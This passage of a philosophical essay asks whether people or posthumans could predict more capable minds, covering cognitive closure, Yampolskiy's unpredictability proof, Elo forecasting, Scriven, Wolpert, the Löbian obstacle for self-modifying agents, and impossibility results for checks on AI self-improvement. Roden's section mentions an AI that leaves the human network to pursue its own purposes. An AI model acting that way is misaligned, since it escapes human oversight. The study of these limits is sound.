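Patel doubted that all humans are universal explainers. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot, for example, find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether such people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they could if they acquired the necessary culture and wanted to learn it enough, much as his own relatives learned languages they had never expected to speak when they were forced to migrate. This answer is hard to refute, because one can attribute any failure to learn to a lack of interest or preparation. Deutsch accepts that no experiment could prove his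 theory wrong. He defends it by arguing that each proposed exception is a bad explanation, because it doesn't explain why the thing should be impossible to understand.

The readers who replied to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* raised a different problem. With an infinite notebook, infinite time and "lots of drugs", one of them wrote, a person could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, but this would have little to do with understanding the result. The function has three simple rules:

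- A(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
- A(*m*, 0) = A(*m* − 1, 1)
- A(*m*, *n*) = A(*m* − 1, A(*m*, *n* − 1))

A child could learn to apply the rules that define the Ackermann function, A(m, n). A(3, 3) is only 61, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and A(4, 3) has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. A(5, 5) is far larger. No mind made of ordinary matter could write it out, but people understand which number the rules define.

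Computing something and understanding it are therefore different abilities. This is a serious problem for Sullivan, who inferred understanding directly from computation. Another reader pointed out that Deutsch does not treat them as the same. But then Deutsch cannot rely on the proof that universal computers exist, because it does not show that anyone is a universal explainer. The first reader also noted that if there were something humans could not think of, no human could offer it as a counterexample.

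Even if people are universal explainers, they may be unable to predict what posthumans will do. Deutsch told Patel that the laws of physics might contain a function whose values nobody could work out. Physicists could still write the function down and study its properties, so in his view it would limit their predictions without stopping them from understanding the physical world. By the same reasoning, a posthuman could understand what its successors are and still be unable to predict what they will do.

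### Cognitive closure

Deutsch's reply to Rees overlooks the possibility that something has an ordinary explanation that other minds can grasp and humans cannot. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued for this possibility in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property or theory. Monkeys may grasp things that rats cannot, and humans things that monkeys cannot. McGinn thinks that humans are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. According to Vlerick and Boudry's *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), he thinks the same about other old philosophical problems, including the self and free will. He suspects that people can understand a thing only by breaking it into simple elements and finding the laws by which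 they combine, and that consciousness cannot be broken down this way.

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into *problems*, which people have not solved but could, and *mysteries*, which creatures like us can never solve. He argues that the human ability to do science is part of our biology and must have limits, like any other biological ability. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further, holding that every finite mind, evolved or not, has a built-in structure that restricts what it can think, as Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) report in *The end of science*. The reading on which singularities repeat needs Fodor's version, because it implies that posthumans will have mysteries too.

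Even if some minds can understand things that others can't, that doesn't arrange them in levels. McGinn writes that different minds have different "biases and blindspots", and two minds can have different blind spots without either ranking above the other. A posthuman might understand consciousness but be unable to grasp something that people find easy. The concepts that a new class of minds gains must also affect what it does, or the class below could predict its behaviour without them. For example, I can predict that a friend with toothache will go to the dentist without knowing how a brain produces pain.

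Vlerick and Boudry set three conditions for cognitive closure: the limit must come from the mind itself, hold in principle and not just for lack of time or money, and be complete. Our inability to observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe is not cognitive closure, because an alien with a better brain could not observe it either. The same goes for events that involve real chance, which even a godlike mind could not predict with certainty. Much of the difficulty in foreseeing the distant future may come from limits like these, which would apply to posthumans as much as to us.

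Their main objection is that McGinn confuses having an accurate theory of something with finding the theory intuitive, both of which people call "understanding". Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. A square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, and each further dimension doubles the number, so a tesseract has 16. Mathematicians can prove this, but probably none of them can picture a tesseract as they can picture a cube. Likewise, quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, even though the physicists who use it find it baffling.

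McGinn's evidence for closure is mostly that the mind-body problem is bewildering and that every proposed answer seems bizarre. This might show that people would find the true theory of consciousness unintuitive, but not that they could never discover it. Vlerick and Boudry add that they have refuted only McGinn's argument, and have not shown that humans could discover every true theory. Their distinction between unintuitive and undiscoverable theories matters for a singularity because forecasting posthuman behaviour requires an accurate theory of posthumans, which need not be intuitive.

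### Extending minds with tools

Critics also object that McGinn and Chomsky discuss the limits of a single unaided brain. Boudry and colleagues point out that people cannot see ultraviolet light or model the climate with their brains alone, but can do both with instruments and computers. Writing extends memory, and working with other people extends other abilities. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists understand it collectively. Since people can combine such aids and keep inventing new ones, Boudry and colleagues think those who believe in permanent mysteries must show that no possible combination would help.

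Nobody could meet that demand, so we learn little from the fact that nobody has. An open-ended supply of tools also need not cover everything, just as the even numbers go on forever without including seven. Still, the argument reasonably puts the burden of proof on McGinn. People have often got around their natural limits, and his only explanation of why consciousness should be different is a conjecture about how we think.

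If a superintelligence counts as one of our tools, people understand what it understands only in the sense that a company director understands the accounts because the company employs an accountant. One reader of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* agreed that if better hardware slowly merged with their brain and became part of their mind, their future self could come to understand anything. But that future self could not explain everything it understood to the present one, any more than an adult could explain to a child in kindergarten how group theory applies to semiconductors. The child could learn each symbol manipulation without knowing what it was for.

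This is a good reply to Deutsch's argument that we can always add hardware. More hardware may let our descendants understand what we cannot, but whether people before a singularity can foresee what follows it depends on what they can understand without that hardware. Posthumans would be in the same position before a second singularity.

Boudry and colleagues also think that any limit to knowledge would more likely be felt gradually than abruptly, with each advance taking more effort than the last until progress became very slow. If understanding one's successors had a limit of this kind, posthumans would find each new class of minds harder to understand than the one before, but might never meet one they could not understand at all. It would then be difficult to say which transition was the second singularity.

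### Thoughts that would take too long

Yudkowsky's objection to Sullivan, that human brains would take billions of years to simulate a greater mind, does not depend on there being things humans can never understand. Even a task that is simple in principle can take too long to finish. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. Deutsch himself told Patel that many cases of it would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

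With *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 different round trips, where the exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it. Five cities give 12 trips, few enough to compare by hand. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe to try them all.

In the early 1960s mathematicians found a much faster method, which is to work out the best way through each small group of cities first, store the answers, and use them to build up larger groups. This takes about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. For 30 cities that is about 10¹² steps, or some 16 minutes at a billion steps a second. Two minds with identical hardware could therefore differ enormously in ability because only one of them knew the method, and the gap would close once it explained the method to the other,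 which takes about a page. Some of a posthuman's superiority might be of this kind, as Hanson would expect, but a gap in raw speed would be harder to close.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. Finding a route through the 30 cities that is shorter than 5,000 kilometres may take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed route by adding up 30 distances. A person could therefore confirm that a posthuman had found such a route without knowing how it did so. Confirming that no shorter route exists is harder, because nobody knows a quick method that works for every set of cities. So people could verify some of a posthuman's conclusions but would have to take others on trust. They could also check an answer only after receiving it, so checking would help them follow a greater mind but not predict it.

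However, a long computation is not always hard to understand. The fastest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second by hand would need over 30 billion years to retrace one second of this work, so by Yudkowsky's standard these machines are already beyond human understanding. Yet meteorologists understand what their computers are doing when they simulate the weather, because they know the equations and can ignore the individual operations. Understanding a computation depends on whether a short description captures the important part. People have such descriptions of programs they wrote. Sullivan assumed that posthuman thoughts would have them too, while Yudkowsky assumed that the most important of those thoughts would not. This seems to be their main disagreement, and neither gave a convincing reason for his assumption.

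A commenter on the LessWrong question *Why do people think humans are stupid* wrote that "Quantity has a quality of its own" and that calling an advantage quantitative does not make it mostly harmless. The commenter is right about the danger an AI might pose. It also means a later transition could be as disruptive as the first without involving a new kind of understanding.

But if running time separates the classes, and each must be hopelessly slow compared with the next, the laws of physics probably leave room for only a few. Suppose that one second of a posthuman's thought takes 10¹⁷ steps, which would take a person about three billion years at one step a second. If its successors exceeded it by the same factor, a second of their thought would take 10³⁴ steps, and the class after them would need 10⁵¹. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most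 about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, however it is arranged. A one-kilogram computer would therefore fall just short of supporting the third class, while one with the mass of the Earth could support a fourth but not a fifth. The factor of 10¹⁷ is only a guess based on Yudkowsky's "billions of years", and smaller gaps would allow more classes.

Some tasks would also take too long for any intelligence. Nielsen pointed out in 1998 that computer scientists had proved certain problems impossible to solve efficiently, and that a superintelligence would face this limit too. Neither posthumans nor their successors would have an advantage over their predecessors on such problems.

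### Learning about posthumans only once they exist

The philosopher David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, agrees with the critics of closure that posthumans need not be beyond human understanding in principle. But he argues that people may be unable to find out what posthumans are like until some exist. If so, people could not predict what lies beyond the first singularity even if there were no levels of understanding above the human.

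Roden starts from the claim that technical changes could make descendants of current humans cease to be human. He counts AIs and copies of minds in computers as descendants, as well as children. He avoids calling the changes enhancements, because posthumans might lose abilities as well as gain them. For instance, a technology that let minds share rich thoughts without words might make language unnecessary. Its users could then lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express and gain another ability for which we have no concept, so it would be hard to say whether they stood above or below us.

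In Roden's account, such beings are posthuman because they break away from a network he calls the "Wide Human". The network consists of people and everything that works together with them, such as languages, cities, domesticated animals and toothbrushes. A phone belongs because it depends on the network and contributes to it. An AI that came to maintain itself and pursue its own purposes outside the network would have disconnected. It need not lack any human essence, just as a colony that becomes independent need not differ in kind from the country that founded it.

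Roden, in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, also answers an objection based on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we could make sense of a language or way of thinking completely foreign to ours. Roden replies that this shows at most that somebody could interpret posthumans, not that we could. But he also rejects fixed limits on human thought, because people can connect their minds to new technologies. In his view, the only necessary limits are those that natural laws place on any thinking system. Humans might therefore lose touch with posthumans simply because of how events turned out.

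Roden bases his case for unpredictability on "weak emergence". An outcome is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts of a system and their interactions, but nobody can work it out without in effect running the whole process. Roden thinks disconnections are weakly emergent, and that one could anticipate them only with a simulation powerful enough that it might itself set off a singularity. For example, if a simulation contained a working posthuman mind, its builders would already have created what they were trying to foresee.

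This is a plausible reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't establish strong unpredictability. The weather also emerges from countless small interactions, and although nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next year, people can say that January will probably be colder than July. Similarly, forecasters might know something about posthumans in general, such as that they will need energy, without being able to simulate any of them. Roden would have to show that disconnection leaves no such regularities, and his claim that disconnection is weakly emergent doesn't show this.

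Roden argues that because our technology might produce posthumans, we have a duty to judge whether this would be good. He thinks we can judge it only by creating posthumans or becoming posthuman, so we have an interest in doing one or the other. He also thinks caution cannot justify refusing, because it requires knowledge of the worst case, which we lack. But he mentions the rapid extinction of all humans as one possible outcome, and we can know this is bad enough to avoid without knowing whether it is the worst case. It would also leave no humans to learn from the experiment.

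Roden's argument applies to posthumans as well as humans. They would have their own network of minds and machines, and part of it could break away. A second disconnection, and a third, would be hard to foresee even if all the minds involved were equally intelligent. Posthumans could study the records of the first, but on Roden's view these would be of limited use, because each disconnection is a separate historical event rather than a step from one fixed kind of mind to another. This supports a version of the repeated reading that doesn't require higher levels of understanding. It does not support the cumulative reading, since networks could go on splitting forever without the splits adding up to anything new.

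## Proofs about predicting a more capable agent

Comparisons between kinds of mind rely heavily on judgement, so several writers have looked for proofs about what one mind can predict about another. The Event Horizon school claims that the future after superintelligence is unpredictable. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* supports this claim by arguing that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would also be a superintelligence, and no human is one.

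### Predicting every decision

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets this argument out as a proof by contradiction. By unpredictability he means that people cannot precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
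2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the superintelligence would do.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as intelligent as it is.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof rules out predicting every decision a superintelligence makes, so a person who correctly predicted 999 of its next 1,000 decisions would not contradict it. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still do better than chance. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these systems are so complicated that the only way to find out what each cell will do is to run them, but Israeli and Goldenfeld could predict the large-scale behaviour of such systems while ignoring the small-scale details.

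Step 3 is the weakest. Suppose a laboratory runs an exact copy of a superintelligent program on a faster computer and gives it the same inputs. If the program involves no chance, an employee can read each decision from the copy before the original reaches it, and so predict everything the superintelligence does without becoming any cleverer. The employee and the copy together do form a superintelligent system, but that means the proof shows only that predicting a superintelligence takes superhuman intelligence somewhere, not necessarily in the predictor's head. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) grade the proof as not rigorous and add the query "definition of superhuman?", so Yampolskiy himself seems to have come to see a problem in this area.

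People before the first singularity cannot predict a more capable agent by running a copy of it, because they have nothing to copy. Posthumans would be in the same position until they had built a successor.

The proof also doesn't depend on how much more intelligent the superintelligence is. It applies to two colleagues, one of them slightly cleverer than the other at everything. If failing to predict every decision were enough for a singularity, there would be one each time a slightly better mind appeared. We can replace "person" with "posthuman" and "superintelligence" with "the posthuman's successor", and the proof still holds. It therefore supports the repeated reading only in a sense so weak that ordinary life is full of examples. Yampolskiy does suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence, which would make the size of the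 gap matter, but this is a separate conjecture that the proof doesn't support.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Chess shows how much people can know about an agent whose actions they cannot predict. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. In building it, the programmers gave up the ability to predict its every move, because with that ability they could have played as well as it did. They still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named after our state of mind when we consider such a program. As the program becomes more capable, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

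The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts numbers on the second half of this. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to about 0.91. With a lead of 800, it is 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99, so the weaker player should expect to score about one point in a hundred games. The weaker player can make this forecast as well as anyone else, even without being able to predict which moves will beat them.

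The forecast also doesn't get worse if the forecaster is far below both players. Someone rated 1,200 who watches a player rated 2,000 face one rated 2,800 can also give the stronger player an expected score of 0.99, even if both players' moves baffle them. In the same way, a human might foresee the result of a contest between a posthuman and its successor. But Elo ratings summarise a long record of games played under fixed rules by players who all want to win, and nobody has such a record for minds that do not exist yet. The formula also assumes that the sides start level, so we could not predict the likely score from the ratings alone if the stronger player began without a queen.

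A forecast of a game's result can contain information that forecasts of the individual moves do not, as an example from Arbital shows. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how probable you think each legal move is. An imaginary opponent called RandomBlue then picks its move at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought very unlikely, you should expect to lose sooner, because it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. In principle, you could work out all the consequences of your move-by-move probabilities and notice that they describe a much weaker player than Deep Blue, but in practice nobody can do that much calculation.

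Chess is an easy case in another way, because the rules list every possible move. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, you can give each a probability of 5% and your forecasts will be right on average, even if you know nothing about chess. Nobody has a list of everything a superintelligence could do. It might succeed by a method we had not imagined and would not recognise as a winning one if we saw it. Yampolskiy calls this "strong cognitive uncontainability". One argument he quotes for expecting it is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the options open to people in the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain.

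Simple closed games such as noughts and crosses are at the other extreme. We already know the best way to play them, so no mind, however intelligent, can do better than we expect. Unpredictability therefore depends on the activity as well as the minds. It also isn't reliable evidence of superiority, because a program that is worse than us overall can still surprise us by searching options that people find hard to think about.

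All of this conflicts with strong unpredictability. Someone who knows what a superintelligence wants can expect it to get much of what it wants, but such forecasts can be no more reliable than our knowledge of its goals.

### What nobody can know yet

Some limits on prediction don't depend on one mind being superior to another. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had found one in the growth of knowledge. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* attacks historicism, the idea that social science can discover the course history must take. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had developed the book's main arguments by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface he announced that he had refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody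 can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise rests on the idea that if we could work out today, in full, what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. A physicist who predicted the exact content of Einstein's theory of relativity in 1900 would have discovered the theory. Popper meant this to apply to any scientific predictor, human or machine, trying to predict its own future results.

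But people often foresee that someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will contain. Doctors can expect a vaccine for a new disease within a few years and plan for it, even though they don't yet know how to make it. Some regularities may also hold whatever anyone discovers, such as the tendency of families to spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports a criticism of this sort by Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are unknowable. Popper's conclusion is safest when restricted to the parts of history that depend on the content of future discoveries.

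This limit also applies only at the frontier of knowledge. A teacher can predict in detail what a class will know by the summer, because the teacher already knows it. Posthumans could likewise predict many of the discoveries that humans would make if left to themselves, but, like us, they could not state their own discoveries in advance. The limit existed in the Middle Ages and would still exist after a singularity, so we cannot use it to locate one. It might matter more, however, if discoveries came faster. If they came a thousand times faster, anyone forecasting the next year would have to allow for a thousand times as many discoveries that nobody had yet made.

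### Predicting someone who resists

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven considered a person who wants to prove a predictor wrong, whom he called a "contrapredictive". Popper's argument doesn't involve anyone trying to be unpredictable. Scriven's condition is that surprising the predictor is worth more to the person than the difference between their best and worst options. Say that dinner at an Italian restaurant is worth 10 to you, dinner at a Chinese one is worth 7, and surprising me is worth 5. If I predict the Italian restaurant, you get 10 by going there and 12 by going to the Chinese one, so you go to the Chinese one. If I predict the Chinese one, you get 7 by going there and 15 by going to the Italian one, so you go to the Italian one.

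Scriven also assumed that the chooser knows all the information the predictor uses and has time to work out what it implies. Suppose this information implied that you would pick the Italian restaurant. You could work that out too, so you would know my prediction and go elsewhere, making the implication false. The information therefore implies either nothing about your choice or something false, so I can't use it to make a correct prediction, even if I keep the prediction secret.

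Scriven replied to the objection that an onlooker can predict you will do the opposite of what I predict. He said this won't work if you also want to prove the onlooker wrong and know what the onlooker knows. Even if you don't care about the onlooker, predicting "not the Italian restaurant" barely narrows down where you will eat in a city with 500 restaurants. He conceded that the number of predictors you can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options you have. If you have two restaurants to choose from and two people predict different ones, you can't prove them both wrong.

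Scriven compared his result with Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently strong and consistent system of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. One can add an unproved truth to the system as a new axiom, but the stronger system will also have unproved truths. Scriven argued that, similarly, learning more about a person makes new predictions possible, but once the person knows what the predictor has learned, there will be new predictions that cannot succeed. If he was right, no being could predict another that shared its information and wanted to defeat its predictions, however intelligent either was.

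The following year Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in the argument. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough computing power to make the prediction, and the chooser can be sure of defeating the prediction only with enough to duplicate the predictor's work. Scriven assumed that both could have enough at once. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it, because how much each side needs depends on how much the other uses.

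As a simple example, suppose that predicting the chooser means retracing all its calculations and then doing one more step, and that duplicating the predictor's work also takes one step more than the predictor used. If the predictor can do *P* steps and the chooser *C*, the predictor can predict the chooser only if *P* is at least *C* + 1, and the chooser can duplicate the predictor's work only if *C* is at least *P* + 1. These conditions can't both be true. A predictor with 1,000 steps finishes and is right if the chooser has 900, but runs out of steps and has to guess if the chooser has 1,100.

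It follows that for any given chooser, some predictor could predict it, and for any given predictor, some chooser could defeat it. Scriven needed the stronger claim that there could be a single chooser whom no possible predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson considered rescuing his argument by giving the chooser unlimited computing power. But if the chooser can have unlimited power, so can the predictor, and each will wait for the other to finish. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true, neither will ever stop calculating, and Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

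I think their objection is decisive against Scriven, but it still leaves predicting an unwilling mind as a contest of calculation, and that matters more for a series of singularities. Posthumans would probably win this contest against humans and lose it against their own successors, so this kind of failure could recur at every stage. It would recur only if the successors had some reason to resist, however, and trading firms with computers of different speeds already compete in the same way. Defeating a prediction does not even require intelligence. A lamp with a keyboard can be wired to light up when someone types "off" and stay dark when someone types "on", which makes either prediction false.

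### Devices that predict each other

The physicist David Wolpert found limits on observation, prediction and memory that do not depend on anyone's motives or computing power. In *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), he noticed that the three have a common structure, and traced the limits to the observer, predictor or rememberer being part of the universe they are trying to know about. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) presents a simpler version of the mathematics.

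Let *u* be one complete possible history of the universe. An *inference device* is a pair of functions of *u*. *X*(*u*) is how somebody has set up the device, including the question they have asked it, and *Y*(*u*) is its answer, yes or no. The device *infers* some quantity Γ if, for every value Γ could have, there is at least one setting with which it correctly answers whether Γ has that value in every possible history where it has that setting. For example, a device that infers whether the sky over Greenwich will be cloudy or clear at noon needs one setting that always gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another that does the same for "Will it be clear?"

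No device can infer everything. If a device is asked at ten o'clock whether the answer it gives at eleven will be "no", it cannot answer correctly. "Yes" is wrong because its answer was not "no", and "no" is wrong because its answer was "no". Wolpert directed this result against the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect, usually called Laplace's demon, that knows every force and position in nature and can therefore predict the whole future. Adding a second demon to answer the questions the first cannot, and an overseer to send each question to the right demon, does not remove the limit, because the demons and their overseer together count as one large device, which has its own question that it cannot answer.

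Wolpert's other theorem is that two *distinguishable* devices cannot infer each other. Devices are distinguishable if any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. He illustrates this with two people, Bob and Alice, who have to answer at the same moment. Bob's question is whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice's is whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". They cannot both be right. If Bob correctly thinks "yes", then Alice is thinking "yes" too, and her answer is wrong because Bob is thinking "yes". If Bob correctly thinks "no", then Alice is also thinking "no", and her answer is wrong because Bob is not thinking "yes".

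The theorem holds even if the universe is finite and has no chance or chaos, the devices are more powerful than any Turing machine, and the "prediction" comes after the event. But it allows one device to infer another, provided the second cannot also infer the first. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. A superintelligence might therefore be able to predict every human answer, in which case no human could infer all of its answers. But the theorem alone gives no reason to think that the superior mind would be the one able to infer the other.

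The limit also rules out only a guarantee that Bob will answer every question correctly, and some of the questions that cause trouble are very contrived. He may still be right about the weather, the price of bread and what Alice will have for lunch. The limit doesn't depend on how intelligent Bob and Alice are, so it applied to people in 1900 and will apply to posthumans and whatever they build. Popper's argument and the part of Scriven's that still holds don't depend on intelligence either, so we cannot use any of these results to show that posthumans would meet a barrier that people have not already met.

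### Trusting a successor

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the Deep Blue example to agents that build more capable agents or rewrite their own code. Such an agent must approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, because if it could work out every action in advance, it would not need the successor. It therefore has to rely on general reasons for thinking that the successor will choose well.

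One might hope that it could find these reasons by proof. Logicians have known since 1955 that there is a difficulty with this, because of a theorem by Martin Löb. Let *T* be a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and let □φ mean "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

In other words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that *T* proves anyway. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction: if *T* proves that it is consistent, then *T* proves a contradiction. One can also get from Gödel's theorem to Löb's in a few steps:

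1. Suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ.
2. Add to *T* the assumption that φ is false, and call the result *T*′. Since *T*′ proves that φ is false, it also proves that *T* does not prove φ.
3. If *T* does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to *T* causes no contradiction. So *T*′ proves that *T*′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So *T*′ is inconsistent, which means that *T* proves φ.

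Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed what this means for an agent that builds a successor like itself. They called such agents "tiling" because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in *T* that the action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, it must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

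The agent does not know which actions its successor will choose, but it knows that the successor will open the gates of a dam, for example, only after proving in *T* that opening them is safe. To conclude that opening them really is safe, the agent needs to prove "if *T* proves that opening the gates is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that opening the gates is safe. The same is true of every other action the successor might take. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proofs only about actions it could have approved itself. If *T* never proves a falsehood, the agent cannot prove that an unsafe action is safe, so it cannot rule out that its successor will "prove" that a disastrous action is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

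The obvious way around this problem is to give the successor a weaker system. Call Peano arithmetic *T*₀. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₃ can trust a successor that reasons in *T*₂, which can trust one in *T*₁, which can trust one in *T*₀. That last agent can use this method to trust only a successor whose system is weaker than Peano arithmetic. A chain that starts from *T*₁₀₀ reaches Peano arithmetic at the hundredth successor, but every agent in it must give its successor a weaker system than its own.

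The later agents need not be less capable in other ways. They could have faster hardware and know far more, and Peano arithmetic is enough for a great deal of ordinary mathematics. But each successor has fewer of the assumptions it would need to justify another. This strange result for a theory of self-improvement shows that the theory demands too much of its agents, since people hand over to their children and colleagues without proving anything about them. Arbital notes that the same problem arises for a single agent deciding whether to spend another minute thinking, because it must trust conclusions it has not reached yet. The problem can therefore arise before there are any posthumans, and without anyone becoming more intelligent.

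Going up the series instead of down is the closest match in logic to the repeated reading. *T*₁ can prove that everything *T*₀ proves is true, and *T*₂ can do the same for *T*₁, but no system in the series can do this for itself or for those above it. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Löb's theorem to a growing series of systems and finds the same limit at every stage. Even without a proof that the next system is reliable, a system may still be able to predict much of what the next one will prove, including every theorem it has proved itself.

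### Partial remedies

The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that require proof, so most of the remedies relax this requirement. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system which assigns probabilities to statements can have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that its own probability for that statement lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but not that it is exactly 0.7. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as a partial way around the obstacle. Its own proposal for self-improving language models requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. This is a much weaker condition, and it doesn't cover what happens after those steps.

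*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self, given the chance. The paper's agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

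In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any plan that involves rewriting its own code, there is then another plan that produces the same behaviour, and so the same results, without the rewriting. The agent therefore never has a positive reason to rewrite itself. The proof is correct, but Demski and colleagues acknowledge that it is not very satisfying. An agent that chooses all its responses in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

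In another version of the theory, the agent makes one decision at a time. This is more realistic, but it means the agent can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, then red is worth $4.50 to it on average and green only $1, so it presses red, although pressing green both times would have earned more. An agent that expects to fall into such traps has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent faces no such traps to prove that it won't want to rewrite itself, and they call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their results therefore avoid Löb's theorem without explaining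 how an agent could come to have good reason to trust its successor.

Löb's theorem can also make trust easier. *Math for AI safety* describes a program called FairBot that plays a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each copy's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Let φ be "both copies cooperate". If there is a proof of φ, each copy will find that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. The proof system can therefore prove □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Both copies cooperate, and neither has to run the other to predict its choice.

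This still works when the programs have limited time. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, and shows that two copies cooperate once that length is large enough. An agent can therefore sometimes predict an equally capable agent without simulating it. However, both programs benefit from being predictable, unlike Scriven's chooser. The proof also concerns a single decision in a game with known rules, whereas an agent that hands over to a successor has to trust it with decisions that neither has thought of yet.

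In practice, developers check an AI system's proposed changes to itself with tests or automated reviewers rather than with proofs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no such check can be perfect. A perfect check would always finish, would approve every genuine improvement and would approve nothing else. To see why none exists, let a program score 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let it score 0 otherwise. The current program always outputs 0, so its score is 0. Someone now proposes a replacement that runs the check on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

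- If the check approves the replacement, it outputs 0, so the check has approved something that is no improvement.
- If the check rejects the replacement, it outputs 1, so the check has rejected a real improvement.

The replacement program behaves like Scriven's chooser. It can always finish duplicating the check's work, as Lewis and Richardson required, because the check has to stop at some point and the replacement may run for longer. Moser and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the check can toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time, or if it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. But a check can still be safe if it is allowed to reject some good changes. For example, a check that rejects every change is safe. The theorem therefore rules out a check that accepts every good change and no bad ones, which is more than a cautious generation of posthumans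 would need.

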